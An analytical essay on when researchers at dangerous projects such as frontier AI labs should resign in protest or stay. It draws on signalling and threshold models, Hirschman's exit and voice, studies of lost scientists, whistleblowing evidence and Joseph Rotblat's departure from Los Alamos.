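Some researchers who leave don't know anything that outsiders don't. A researcher may have formed her view by thinking hard about published papers. Her judgement may be excellent, but an outsider who has read the same papers already has most of her evidence. Another researcher may have watched a safety test fail and a manager overrule the result, which is new information that only an insider has.

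Secrecy law, a confidentiality clause or a non-disparagement agreement may keep her from describing the test. If she could speak freely, her silence about particulars would suggest that she had none. Once outsiders know that a contract binds her, they can't draw that conclusion, and they can't tell whether she has a terrible secret or only a general unease. Rotblat was under orders to keep his reasons to himself, so the American public learned nothing from his departure in 1944.

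Finally, outsiders have to be able to check the claim. Suppose the head of testing says that the system failed a particular test on 3 March and that his director signed a waiver. An inspector can ask for the waiver. Say she would find it with probability 90% if the project is gravely dangerous and 5% if it is not. The resignation put the probability of grave danger at 56%. Finding the waiver raises that to 96%, and failing to find it lowers it to 12%. The particulars matter more than the resignation did, and they are risky for a liar to give because the company could produce the test record.

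A warning without particulars is hard to verify or act on. If a departing researcher says only that the company is reckless, the company can deny it in equally general terms, and nobody can check who is right. A legislator who believes her still doesn't know which practice to ban. A sincere but mistaken researcher would also say the same thing.

How much the sacrifice matters depends on the audience. *Signaling to Experts* extends Spence's model to employers who differ in how well they can judge workers directly. Something similar applies to resignations. A scientist at a rival laboratory may be able to test a departing researcher's technical claim herself and ignore what the researcher gave up to make it, but a senator's aide may have little else to judge it by.

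### When one departure leads to others

A departure may also lead colleagues to leave or speak out themselves. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, gave the standard account of such chains. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before he does. Granovetter described 100 people in a square with thresholds running from 0 to 99, one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins him, and soon all 100 are rioting. If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, the riot ends with one broken window. A newspaper would report the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with one troublemaker among them, though 99 of the 100 people are the same.

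One resignation can lead to nine more in a team of ten researchers who all have doubts about their project. Suppose each will resign in protest once a certain number of colleagues have publicly done so, and these thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. Let F(n) be the number of people whose threshold is n or lower. If n people have publicly resigned by this week, F(n) will have done so by next week, and the chain stops when F(n) = n. Here F(0) = 1, F(1) = 2, and so on, so one more person resigns each week until all ten have.

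That happens if the first researcher announces why she is leaving. If she instead says she wants more time with her family, her colleagues count no protest resignations, so the researcher with a threshold of 1 stays, and so does everyone else. The team has also lost the only member who was willing to go first. The remaining nine have thresholds from 1 to 9, so none of them will resign in protest unless something changes those thresholds.

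A public resignation can also fail. If the researcher with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, F(1) would be 1 and no one would follow the first person to resign. The average threshold is 4.5 in the original team and 4.6 in the changed one, so a manager could know the general mood very well and still not know whether one resignation will lead to nine more or to none.

*Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) explained why revolutions are so hard to predict. People who dislike a government gain by publicly siding with whichever camp looks stronger, but they suffer psychologically from hiding what they think. While the opposition looks weak, most of them hide their dislike, so everyone underestimates how many others share it. In September 1977 the CIA judged the Shah of Iran's position to be very secure; he fled 16 months later. *Now out of Never* (1991) applied the same theory to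 the collapse of communism in Eastern Europe.

Kuran's model also includes many cases in which no revolution starts. In one of his examples, a revolution starts if people come to believe that more than 20% of the public supports the opposition. In another, they must believe that more than half does. In a third, no such belief is enough, because too few people want change or the rewards of loyalty are too great. Rising discontent alone does not start a revolution in the model. Kuran also gave people different weights, so an army lieutenant in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote region. This is another reason to expect a senior resignation to have more effect than a junior one.

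Unlike Iranians under the Shah, researchers in some company laboratories argue about the dangers quite openly, so a resignation there has less hidden agreement to reveal. Where a lot of agreement is hidden, an anonymous staff survey might reveal it just as well without anyone leaving. Cascades are also uncommon. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) used simulations to test Kuran's explanation of why they are possible but rare. People remember a resignation that others followed better than the many that led to nothing.

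A precedent can influence people more slowly than a cascade. Granovetter defines a threshold as the point at which the benefits of acting exceed the drawbacks, and he expected teachers without tenure to need more colleagues already on strike before joining than tenured teachers would. If a researcher resigns in protest, others will see resigning as less risky if she finds good work within a few months, and as more risky if she is still unemployed after two years. This may affect their decisions years later and at other companies.

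### Pledges to leave together

Researchers who are all willing to leave may still stay because nobody wants to go first. Suppose that all ten researchers have a threshold of 5, meaning that each would resign only if five others already had. None of them resigns. A conditional pledge could solve this by having each researcher promise to resign if at least six people sign. Anyone who then has to resign will do so with at least five others, which meets everyone's threshold, so they can all sign.

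Signing the list may be dangerous if managers can see it. Someone the team trusts could keep the names private until six people have signed. A bigger weakness is that nothing makes signers keep their promise. Managers who hear of the pledge can offer promotions to three signers, and if the others doubt that those three will leave, they may back out too. The pledge works only among people who already trust each other a good deal.

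A threat to leave together can work without anybody leaving. Managers lose more when people leave together, so they have a reason to negotiate once they learn the threat is real. In that case the threat of exit has strengthened voice, which is one half of Hirschman's theory.

### Hirschman on leaving and complaining

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Hirschman argued that people who can easily leave an organisation have less reason to try to improve it. Those who care most about its quality are often the first to leave, and they would also have complained most effectively. One of his examples was the Nigerian railway, whose most demanding customers switched to lorries when these became available. The railway's managers could survive the lost revenue because the state would cover it, and they no longer faced the customers most likely to complain. A rich laboratory with hundreds of applicants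 for every post may similarly be able to replace the researchers who leave and no longer face their complaints.

Gehlbach (2006), in *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, expressed the argument as a game in which leaders choose a policy x between 0 and 1. Members want x to be high, while leaders want it low. For a dangerous project, x could stand for how much care the managers take. If the members leave, they get a payoff qC and the leaders get qL. These payoffs sum to less than 1, so both sides can do better if the members stay.

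Members who have not organised have to take what they are offered, and the leaders offer just enough to keep them, x = qC. Members who have organised can bargain. If the two sides split the gains equally, the result is

x = (1 + qC − qL) / 2.

Members organise only if the improvement outweighs the burden of organising, w, that is, if w < (1 − qC − qL) / 2.

If qC = 0.2, qL = 0.2 and w = 0.25, organising raises x from 0.2 to 0.5. The gain of 0.3 exceeds w, so the staff organise. If a rival company then starts hiring and qC rises to 0.4, organising would produce an x of 0.6, but the staff can get 0.4 without it. The gain of 0.2 is less than w, so they stop organising and x falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The staff are better off, because their benefit net of w rises from 0.25 to 0.4. But the project is less careful, which shows up in x and not in the staff's net benefit.

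Replaceability has a similar effect. Suppose qC stays at 0.2 but the leaders can replace people easily, so qL rises to 0.4. The gain from organising is again only 0.2, and again the staff don't organise. If a researcher's departure would hardly hurt the project, her objections may therefore have little effect while she is there.

In the model, leaders always want to suppress voice, but they don't always want to prevent exit. East Germany pushed some of its loudest critics to emigrate to the West. A company can do this more gently by offering an unhappy researcher a generous settlement to leave.

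In Gehlbach's model, the members are all identical and know everything about one another, so in equilibrium nobody leaves. The model can show how the threat of leaving affects a bargain, but it cannot represent one worried researcher who resigns while her colleagues stay.

### The staff who remain

When worried researchers leave more often than their colleagues, the worried share of the staff can fall even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose that 30 of a laboratory's 100 researchers are seriously worried about its work. Each year a fifth of the worried researchers leave, along with a twentieth of the rest. The laboratory fills every post, and one recruit in ten is worried. About 25 researchers are worried after one year, 17 after three years, and between 12 and 13 after five.

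A proposal to delay a release might once have had the support of nearly a third of the staff, but now an eighth support it. A manager who surveys the remaining staff could sincerely report that confidence in the project has grown. The loss is worse if the people who left spoke up readily, because colleagues who share their worries will then wait for somebody else to begin. It is also worse if they sat on the committees that approve tests. Each may have had good reasons to leave, and none would have seen their own departure make much difference.

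### East Germany in 1989

Hirschman later found a case that did not fit his theory that departures weaken protest. For forty years East Germany had seemed to support it. East Germans could hope to reach West Germany, which shared their language and gave them citizenship. At least 10,000 a year emigrated even after the Berlin Wall went up, and after the failed uprising of 1953 there was less open opposition than in neighbouring countries. But when Hungary opened its border with the West in 1989, tens of thousands of East Germans left through it, and protest at home grew until the government fell.

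In *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* (1993), Hirschman described how flight and demonstrations together brought down the East German regime. He credited the Leipzig sociologist Detlef Pollack with pointing out that this contradicted his earlier model, insofar as it treated exit and voice mainly as rivals. Some Leipzig demonstrators chanted that they were staying. Activists later told him that this was partly a warning that the government would not get rid of them.

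Gehlbach describes several ways the departures could have encouraged the protests. The government's failure to stop people leaving suggested that it might not crush a demonstration either. The number who left showed those who stayed how many of their neighbours were unhappy, as in Kuran's theory. People who felt loyal to the place, if not to the regime, saw it emptying and felt obliged to speak out.

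This worked only up to a point. Gehlbach reports that Steven Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim compared East German localities and found that more departures went with more protest where few people had left, but with less protest where many had. This is a correlation, and local grievances could have caused both the departures and the protests, but the decline in protest is what one would expect if a town runs out of people to organise a march. Pfaff later built a fuller theory of collective action on the case in *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany* (2006).

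Leonard Schoppa, writing about Japan, argued that reform is most likely when exit is either small or very large, and least likely in between. When few people leave, those who remain complain loudly, and when a great many leave, the organisation has to respond even if nobody is complaining. On that view, a steady trickle of departures by worried researchers could be the least effective pattern, because it would remove the critics without slowing the work.

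A laboratory can hire replacements for the people who leave, whereas the East German state could not replace those who crossed the Hungarian border. The laboratory's remaining staff would therefore have to speak up quickly, before new hires who accepted the job knowing about the controversy outnumber them.

### Staying too long

The case for staying has its own weakness, because it can justify waiting indefinitely. A researcher who disagrees with a decision can tell herself that a more important one is coming and that she should save her credibility for it. She can reason the same way when that decision comes. If the project really is becoming more dangerous, she will be right each time that a more important decision lies ahead, and she may never object to anything.

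In 1970, Hirschman considered why American officials who doubted the Vietnam War did not resign. He observed that the worse a policy becomes, the more an official can believe that his presence is preventing something worse, so leaving gets harder the longer he waits. He also described how a government can use a dissenter by making him the official critic. His colleagues listen politely, but they can predict what he will say and discount it in advance. They can then tell themselves that they have heard both sides, and the critic can feel that he has done his duty.

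Hirschman saw more than cowardice in this. Nobody can fully leave an organisation whose product affects everybody. A customer who switches toothpaste no longer has to care how the old one tastes, but an official who resigns over a war still lives in the country fighting it, and a researcher who resigns from a weapons laboratory still lives in a world with the weapon. She therefore has a reason to stay if staying would make the weapon safer, and a reason to keep arguing from outside if she leaves.

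Gehlbach distinguishes loyalty that makes it painful to leave from loyalty that makes it easier to speak up. The first kind may keep a researcher in her post without making her say anything, and her managers can then take less notice of her because they know she won't leave.

One defence is for a researcher to write down in advance which event would make her resign and the date by which she expects to know whether it has happened, then give a copy to a friend who works elsewhere. She could also list what the project has done differently in the past year because of her. If the list is empty, her influence is mostly something she hopes to have later.

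### When leaving does more, and when staying does

The project's critics lose very little when a researcher leaves if she would otherwise have kept quiet, but they lose a great deal if she would have blocked a dangerous test. Someone who has a veto, or whose objections have recently changed a decision, should usually have a strong reason before leaving. So should someone who would have to leave in silence, because the project would lose her caution and neither her colleagues nor the public would learn anything from her departure.

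Leaving looks better for a researcher who is one of the few people to have seen the whole project, if she can point to a document that an inspector has the power to request. It also matters whether her colleagues are close to acting themselves. If they are, her resignation may lead others to act who would never have gone first. Otherwise, they lose the person most likely to lead them, and the next objection will be easier to ignore.

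A researcher whom the project would struggle to replace can start by objecting and making it clear that she is prepared to resign. She can still resign next year if nothing changes, but she probably couldn't come back if she resigned now and regretted it. That is a good reason to object first, provided that she really would resign later. The threat gives her no leverage if her managers come to think that she won't.

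## Studies that measure the loss of researchers and count protest resignations

A researcher who threatens to resign has leverage only if losing her would hurt the project. Economists have estimated how much research suffers when a researcher is suddenly lost. Most studied scientists and inventors who died, and one studied the scientists whom the Nazi government expelled from German universities.

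These studies use deaths rather than resignations because people often resign when a project is already going badly, so its output might have fallen even if they had stayed. Suppose a group of scientists who lost a colleague goes from ten papers a year to nine, while a similar group that lost nobody goes from ten to eleven. The estimated loss is two papers a year, because the first group would presumably have reached eleven as well.

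Studies of researchers' deaths and of the Nazi dismissals are a fair test of the replaceability argument, but they don't show how a public resignation affects what people believe. A biologist's fatal heart attack doesn't suggest that her laboratory is dangerous, and her colleagues don't have to decide whether to leave in protest. The Nazi dismissals were evidence about the German government, but they gave outsiders no reason to think that physics was dangerous.

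### The colleagues left behind

The 112 star life scientists whom Azoulay and colleagues studied had 5,267 co-authors on the faculties of American medical schools, or about 47 each. The 5 to 8% fall in the co-authors' output became statistically significant only three or four years after the star's death, and then it kept growing. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that a star's last ideas take time to run out, and that medical researchers may not feel the loss until they next apply for a grant.

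The loss of the star's ideas seems to have hurt co-authors more than the loss of the star's labour or connections. On average, they had last published with the star nine years before the star died, so most were not in the middle of a joint project. Those whose topics were closest to the star's lost the most. If the stars had mainly helped their co-authors get money, co-authors of stars with ties to the government's grant panels should have done worse than the others, but they did not. *Cognitive Distance, Spillovers, and Complementarity* (Si and Wang, 2026), a newer study of scientists' deaths, found that high-quality output fell significantly only among collaborators who were intellectually close to the person who died.

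If 47 co-authors each lose 5 to 8% of their output, the total loss is roughly the output of two to four of them. That is a large loss for one death to cause, but it is spread over a whole field. Only about 12% of the co-authors, or five or six people, worked at the star's institution. If each of them lost 8%, the institution would lose less than half of one person's output, in addition to the star's own.

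The simple calculation of how long a departure delays a project leaves out this effect, but including it changes the result little. A project of 200 researchers with two years to run might lose 6 person-months when one of them leaves and a successor takes over. If six close colleagues also work 8% less productively for the whole two years, the project loses another 11.5 person-months, and the delay grows from about one day to under three. This estimate is on the high side, because the medical researchers' losses took longer than two years to show up clearly.

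Inventors depend on particular partners more directly. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, used American tax and patent records to follow the co-inventors of 4,714 inventors who died at 60 or younger. They matched each dead inventor with a living one of the same age who had applied for the same number of patents, and compared the two sets of co-inventors. Eight years after the death, co-inventors who had lost a partner earned 4% less than they otherwise would have, and their citation-weighted patent output was 15% lower. The records do not give causes of death, so some co-inventors may have expected the loss, but the decline began only after the death.

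Most of the lost patents would have been the pair's joint work, and the loss was greatest for pairs who had collaborated a lot. Jaravel and colleagues concluded that two inventors learn how to work with each other over several projects, which even an equally clever new partner would have to learn from the beginning. Inventors who only worked for the same firm were not affected in the same way, so a departure probably harms the work of a few people whom a manager could name in advance.

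A team that leaves together therefore keeps its experience of working together, which its members would lose if they left one at a time. If the whole team joins a rival, the old project loses that experience and the rival gains it, which is little help to someone who wanted to slow the technology down.

### The dismissals in Nazi Germany

Deaths usually remove one researcher at a time, but the dismissals in Nazi Germany show what happens when many leave at once. In April 1933 the new government passed a law to remove Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included most professors. In *Peer Effects in Science*, an early version of his study, Waldinger (2009) traced the physicists, chemists and mathematicians at all 33 German universities from 1925 to 1938. Within two years the government had dismissed 13.6% of the physicists, 13.1% of the chemists and 18.3%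 of the mathematicians. Göttingen lost more than half of its mathematicians, while some departments lost nobody, so Waldinger could compare departments with different losses.

In the published version, *Peer effects in science*, Waldinger (2012) reported that losing even very good colleagues made no difference to the productivity of the scientists who stayed in the same department. He had expected them to publish less. Productivity did fall among the lost scientists' co-authors, many of whom worked at other universities. In the 2009 version, losing a co-author of average quality reduced a scientist's productivity by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry, but only if the two had published together in the previous four years.

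The departments as a whole still did much worse. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compared the dismissals with the Allied bombing of university buildings. Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how much output normally varies), and the loss lasted. Losing 10% of its facilities lowered output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered. Dismissing a star did far more damage than dismissing an ordinary scientist, because stars attract other good scientists.

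These results are consistent. The scientists who stayed carried on much as before, but their departments lost the work of those who left and could not recruit equally good replacements. Most of the vacancies went unfilled for some time. For the replaceability argument, this means that successors were worse, came late, or never came.

German universities had unusual trouble finding successors, though, because the law that created the vacancies also barred many of the best candidates from filling them. A company that loses a seventh of its researchers can raise salaries and hire from anywhere. The German figures are probably close to the worst harm a mass departure does to an institution that still has its buildings and budget.

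The dismissals also reduced the supply of future researchers. In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) followed people who took doctorates in mathematics at German universities between 1923 and 1938. A one-standard-deviation fall in faculty quality lowered a student's chance of publishing the thesis in a top journal by 13 percentage points, and the chance of ever becoming a full professor by 10. An effect like this reaches a field years later, when a project under way when the researchers left has probably finished.

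Some of the scientists who left could have stayed. The 1933 law exempted people who had fought at the front in the First World War, had lost a father or son in it, or had held their posts since 1914. The Nobel laureates James Franck and Fritz Haber were exempt, but both left. Waldinger regards such people as leaving in anticipation of a later dismissal, because the government abolished the exemptions in 1935. On that view, German science would have lost their labour within about two years anyway. Their early departure may have greatly changed how other people saw the regime, but publication records can't measure that effect.

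### Newcomers to the field

A researcher who worries about a whole technology will want to know whether the field would slow down without her. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), using the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists. They compared 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had been active with about 31,000 subfields whose eminent scientists were still alive.

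After a star researcher died, their former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Collaborators had written only about a ninth of the papers before the death, so the increase among everyone else outweighed the drop among collaborators. Overall, the subfield grew by about 5%, although that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change.

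Most of the extra papers came from outsiders who had done little or no work in the subfield while the star was alive. They worked on the subfield's central problems but drew on different, more recent research and seldom cited the star. Their papers were also unusually likely to become highly cited. The stars had probably not been blocking these outsiders, since only three of the 452 had recently sat on government grant panels and another three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that outsiders had instead been reluctant to challenge so eminent a person. Fewer newcomers seem to have entered subfields where the remaining researchers formed a tight group, although the difference was not statistically significant.

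This is bad news for someone who hopes to slow a field by leaving it, but it suggests that the loss of a leading figure can redirect research, though not necessarily towards safety. The outsiders may be less cautious than their predecessor. A resignation also may not have the same effect as a death. An eminent scientist who resigns can go on publishing, reviewing papers and telling newcomers that they are wrong, so outsiders who were afraid to challenge her may still be afraid.

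Azoulay and colleagues also warned against applying their results to "big science", where the equipment is so expensive that a few large teams make up the entire field. The Manhattan Project was of that kind, and frontier AI is close to it. An outsider can test a good idea about yeast genetics in an ordinary laboratory, but testing one about training the largest AI models takes a great deal of computing power, so the outsider usually has to join a company that owns it. In such a field, the newcomers who replace a leading researcher are more likely to be people her former employer hires.

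### What it costs an employer to replace someone

Most employees are not stars, and an ordinary employer cares more about filling the post than about the future of a field. In *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024) examined 34,000 unexpected deaths of workers in German firms with fewer than 30 employees. If a firm could instantly hire an equally good replacement, a machinist's death would not affect the other machinists' pay. Otherwise, the firm would pay more to keep the remaining machinists because they would have become more valuable.

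After a worker died, colleagues earned about 0.6% more the following year and were more likely to stay with the firm. Their extra pay totalled €4,241 per firm over five years, about 13% of what the dead worker had earned in a year. The raises went mainly to people in the same occupation, and were larger where few other people nearby did that kind of work. When a manager or a highly skilled specialist died, colleagues in other occupations earned less, presumably because the dead person had made their work more valuable.

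Jäger and colleagues estimated from these changes in pay that replacing a worker costs a firm between 65% and 278% of the worker's annual salary. The lowest figure allows for the fact that some of the extra pay may have been for longer hours. Employers had usually estimated in surveys that hiring and training cost about one month's pay. Each hire also costs more when a firm has to hire more people at once, which is another reason a group that leaves together does more damage per person.

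The study measured the firm's loss in money and had no data on how much work it lost. That difference matters for dangerous projects. Spending two or three years' salary to replace someone is a serious expense for a bakery, but a well-funded laboratory can pay that many times over without finishing any later.

Large companies also fill gaps with their own staff. Poege, Gaessler and colleagues (2022), in *Filling the Gap*, studied the collaborators of 845 German inventors who died unexpectedly. Overall, the collaborators became moderately less productive, but those who worked for the same employer as the dead inventor did not, on average. They were also more likely to be promoted and less likely to leave their employer.

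Poege and colleagues argue that the employer needs someone to keep the project going, can't easily find an outsider who knows it, and therefore gives money, staff or a better job to the people who do. The promotions came immediately, before any difference in productivity had appeared, so they can't have been rewards for better work. Companies that build AI have more in common with these employers than with a medical school. However, "lost nothing" refers only to the survivors' patents. The company still lost whatever the dead inventor would have patented, and we can't tell from a count of patents whether a project finished late.

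Both German studies suggest that a departure gives bargaining power to the people who stay. Colleagues who share the leaver's worries could use that power to demand more safety tests. The inventors and workers in these studies seem to have used it to get higher pay and promotions, which is unsurprising because nobody had left over a disagreement. A newly promoted researcher has more to lose by resigning, so an employer that responds to a protest resignation by promoting the leaver's closest colleagues may prevent another, even unintentionally.

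The replaceability argument is wrong about the details but roughly right about a single departure from a large project. Successors take longer to arrive and are more expensive than it assumes, and some of what a good researcher contributes is never replaced. But most measured losses are around 5 to 15% of the output of a small group of people, and build up over years. The exception is when a large part of an institution leaves at once.

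### How many people resign in protest

Studies of deaths can't show how often people leave on principle or what becomes of them. The best-known work on those questions, Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck's *Resignation in Protest* (1975), examined senior American officials who resigned during the twentieth century. According to Time magazine's review, American officials tended to leave quietly and thank the president, while British ones often left noisily over a political principle.

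British and American officials have different reasons to speak out when they resign. A British minister who resigns normally keeps a seat in Parliament and can immediately attack the policy there. The US Constitution forbids cabinet secretaries to sit in Congress, so those who resign have no seat from which to do the same.

The Americans who did protest suffered for it. Only 3% ever regained a position as high as the one they had left, and only 11.8% were readmitted to government. These percentages would correspond to one person and four people out of 34, so a few different careers would have changed them considerably. They also need to be compared with the figures for officials who leave quietly, plenty of whom never hold high office again either. Still, the book's reputation has lasted. JURIST's *Muslim Ban or Otherwise* (2017), a legal commentary on whether officials should resign over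 a policy they oppose, drew on it to conclude that anyone who hopes to work at a high level in Washington again should not resign in protest.

Clark (2021) found that officials who resigned on principle from the federal government during Donald Trump's first term often explained their decisions in moral terms. During his second term, the watchdog group CREW published *Public servants with nearly 450 years of experience have resigned in protest*, which lists 72 officials who resigned publicly after being asked to do something they thought illegal or contrary to their oath. At least 19 of them had served at their agencies for ten years or more.

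The 72 people on CREW's list amount to about one in 30,000 of the US government's more than two million civilian employees, which suggests that public protest is rare. However, most federal employees never received an order they thought illegal, and the list leaves out anyone who received one and left quietly. There is no comparable list of policy changes caused by resignations, and the number of resignations does not show how many policies changed.

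### How often whistleblowing works

The evidence is somewhat better on people who report wrongdoing, whether or not they leave. Janet Near and Marcia Miceli, who have studied whistleblowers since the 1980s, call a report effective if the wrongdoing stops at least partly because of it and within a reasonable time. This definition is close to a measure of counterfactual effect, and it is hard to apply. Researchers have often had to ask whistleblowers whether the wrongdoing stopped. Some don't know, and those who lost a career over a report have a reason to believe it achieved something.

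It is easier to establish who exposed a fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of the cases, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the regulator responsible for exposing such fraud, 7%. Among the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, quit under duress or seen their responsibilities change significantly.

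Money made a large difference to whether employees exposed fraud. The government is often the victim of health care fraud, and American law can give a whistleblower a share of the money the government recovers. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries.

Insiders can therefore reveal things that professional monitors miss, but exposure does more in a case of fraud than it would in most dangerous projects. Fraud is illegal, so once an employee has exposed it, prosecutors and shareholders can use existing law to stop it and punish the company. If an AI researcher reveals that her employer is taking a large but lawful risk, no court has to act. Her report may still lead to a new law or embarrass the company into changing its practices, but these outcomes are much less certain. The fraud figures also leave out every case that nobody discovered,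 including those in which managers suppressed an employee's internal complaint.

### How replaceable AI researchers are

The evidence on frontier AI labs is thinner, and comes mainly from what they pay and how often their staff move. In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A company doesn't offer that much for someone it could replace with the next good applicant, so at least a few researchers must be very scarce, or companies must believe they are.

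The same offers show that a rich lab can fill its vacancies by hiring a competitor's researchers, which leaves the competitor with vacancies instead. The lab may also be paying partly for what the recruit knows about the competitor's methods.

Retention figures suggest that AI labs routinely lose staff. The venture capital firm SignalFire reported in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. These companies kept improving their models while losing between a fifth and just over a third of new recruits within two years. If a lab of 1,000 people loses 15% of them a year, about three leave every week, so one more resignation for reasons of conscience makes little difference to the labour available.

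SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to leave Anthropic for OpenAI, and that the ratio between DeepMind and Anthropic was nearly eleven to one. Some of those who moved to Anthropic may have preferred its approach to safety and others may have wanted shares in a fast-growing company, but in either case they went on building frontier models.

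These averages don't show the effect of losing the people who matter most to a schedule. A lab may have only a handful of researchers who know how to rescue a large training run when it starts to fail, and it can't hire people with their experience in a week, however much it pays. The inventor studies suggest that such people are most valuable in the teams where they learned to work together. If one of them resigned in the middle of a run, it could cause a significant delay, while the loss of most other staff would probably cause a delay of a few days at most.

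AI is changing this estimate. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who said they used its AI model, Claude, in about 60% of their work. More than half said they could completely hand over no more than a fifth of their work, so they were still doing or checking most of it. They were using 2025 models, and newer ones need less help.

When 20 people leave a 200-person project together and only five successors are available, the project finishes about two months late if people do all the work. The same loss delays it by one month if AI systems do half the work, and by about six days if they do nine-tenths. If AI systems did all the research that produces better AI systems, which is called recursive self-improvement, the project would not be delayed even if every human researcher resigned.

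The calculation assumes that the AI systems work just as well without the people who left, which may not be true at first. If experiments run ten times as fast but a few people still have to choose them and decide whether to trust the results, a week without those people loses as much work as ten weeks would have before. Automation could then make those few people harder to replace, even as it makes most of their colleagues easier to replace. How long this lasts depends on how soon AI systems can also choose experiments and judge the results.

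On 16 September 2026, employees of AI companies told CNN that they feared automation would soon end their bargaining power. If they are right, their threat to resign will weaken as the models improve. A researcher who saves that threat for a more important decision may find that by then her managers can do without her. Her managers have a reason to prolong talks with staff, because a walkout would harm them less with each month that passes. Staff who want to influence later decisions would do better to use their leverage now to secure something that will outlast it, such as a binding right for outside inspectors to see the results of safety tests.

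## Scientists who left or refused nuclear weapons work

Nobody can measure the effect of Joseph Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos as economists measured the loss of star scientists, because there is no comparable project in which he stayed. A case history can still narrow the range of possible effects. Dates can rule out some causes, and knowing what was holding up a project limits how much one person's absence could have delayed it. Sometimes a colleague in nearly the same position stayed, which gives a rough idea of what the person who left might have done by staying.

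### Why Rotblat joined and why he left

Rotblat's experiments in Warsaw in early 1939 showed that a splitting uranium atom releases spare neutrons, and he realised that a chain reaction might make a bomb. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he said that he tried to put the idea out of his mind because weapons were no business of a pure scientist, but worried that German scientists might not have the same scruples. That August he consulted his old professor, Ludwik Wertenstein. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, recorded in 1989, Wertenstein would not advise him but said he would not do such work himself. Germany invaded Poland within days. By November, Rotblat had asked James Chadwick, who ran the physics laboratory in Liverpool, for permission to begin the work. He reasoned that if Hitler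 had a bomb, only the threat of retaliation could stop him using it. According to the biography *Joseph Rotblat* (2009), he later rejected this argument because he came to think that Hitler would have used a bomb whatever the consequences.

Rotblat told the Boston broadcaster WGBH that by 1941 his team and others in Britain had established that a bomb was scientifically feasible. British findings like these helped persuade Roosevelt to expand the American project that October. When Rotblat stopped working on the bomb three years later, the project still had those results.

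Joseph Rotblat reached Los Alamos early in 1944. In March, General Groves came to dinner at Chadwick's house, where Rotblat was living, and said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat wrote in 1985 that this felt like the betrayal of an ally whose soldiers were dying by the thousands every day. He admitted that he might not have Groves's exact words, and in a 1989 interview he recalled a weaker version, in which Groves called this one purpose of the project.

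*The Bomb, the Hubris, and the Spectre* (Girlando, 2026) states that Rotblat decided to quit immediately after this dinner, but by his own account he stayed for another nine months. During that time, the physicist Niels Bohr told him to expect a nuclear arms race after the war. The size of the American effort also made him doubt that Germany, which was fighting on several fronts, could be ahead. Then Chadwick told him that, according to intelligence reports, the Germans were not working on a bomb. Jeremy Bernstein, a physicist who asked Rotblat about it by e-mail, wrote in The New York Review of Books that Groves's remark had shocked Rotblat but that he left because of the news about Germany.

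When Chadwick passed on Rotblat's request to leave, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos showed him a thick dossier alleging that Rotblat was a spy who planned to return to England and then parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. The agents had based it on Rotblat's visits to a woman in Santa Fe, which Chadwick had allowed although they broke a security rule. Rotblat could prove that he had been elsewhere on some of the dates they had recorded. The intelligence chief conceded that the dossier was worthless but still forbade Rotblat to discuss his reasons for leaving. Bernstein adds that security officials threatened to arrest him if he did. Rotblat and Chadwick agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, Tola, whom he had last seen in Warsaw in 1939. This was true, but it was not his only reason. He did not yet know that the Nazis had murdered her.

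Nearly all of this account comes from Rotblat himself, forty years or more after the events. His biographer, Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, calls the circumstances of his departure "far more complicated than the moralistic account" of 1985, though "no less noble". Chadwick saw obvious advantages in having him back in Liverpool, where he could revive the depleted department and organise the nuclear data that British scientists were bringing home. Papers in Rotblat's archive also conflict with some parts of his story, according to *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013). This evidence suggests that his move suited British physics as well as his conscience, and that he might have gone home before the end of the war anyway, but it does not show that he invented his objection.

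### What his departure did at the time

Los Alamos was without Rotblat for less than seven months before the Trinity test. If nobody had picked up any of his work, and the laboratory had 1,000 scientists and technicians as productive as he was, which is probably too few, making up the lost work would have taken all of them about five hours. The delay could have been longer only if the bomb's completion had to wait for his work, and apparently it didn't. He had been measuring the gamma rays that accompany fission. The hard problem was implosion, in which shaped explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium evenly from all sides, and he said in the 1989 interview that this was not his field.

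His colleagues also learned almost nothing from his departure, because they believed he was going home for personal reasons and gave him a farewell party. In the threshold model of resignations, anyone at Los Alamos who was waiting for someone else to resign in protest first would still have counted none.

The ban may have suppressed information more useful than Rotblat's example. He recalled hearing Chadwick's news about the German project in October 1944. This surprised Martin Sherwin, the historian interviewing him, because the direct evidence came later, from an American intelligence mission called Alsos, and took even longer to reach Los Alamos. If Rotblat had the date right, he knew months before most of his colleagues that the reason many of them had joined no longer applied.

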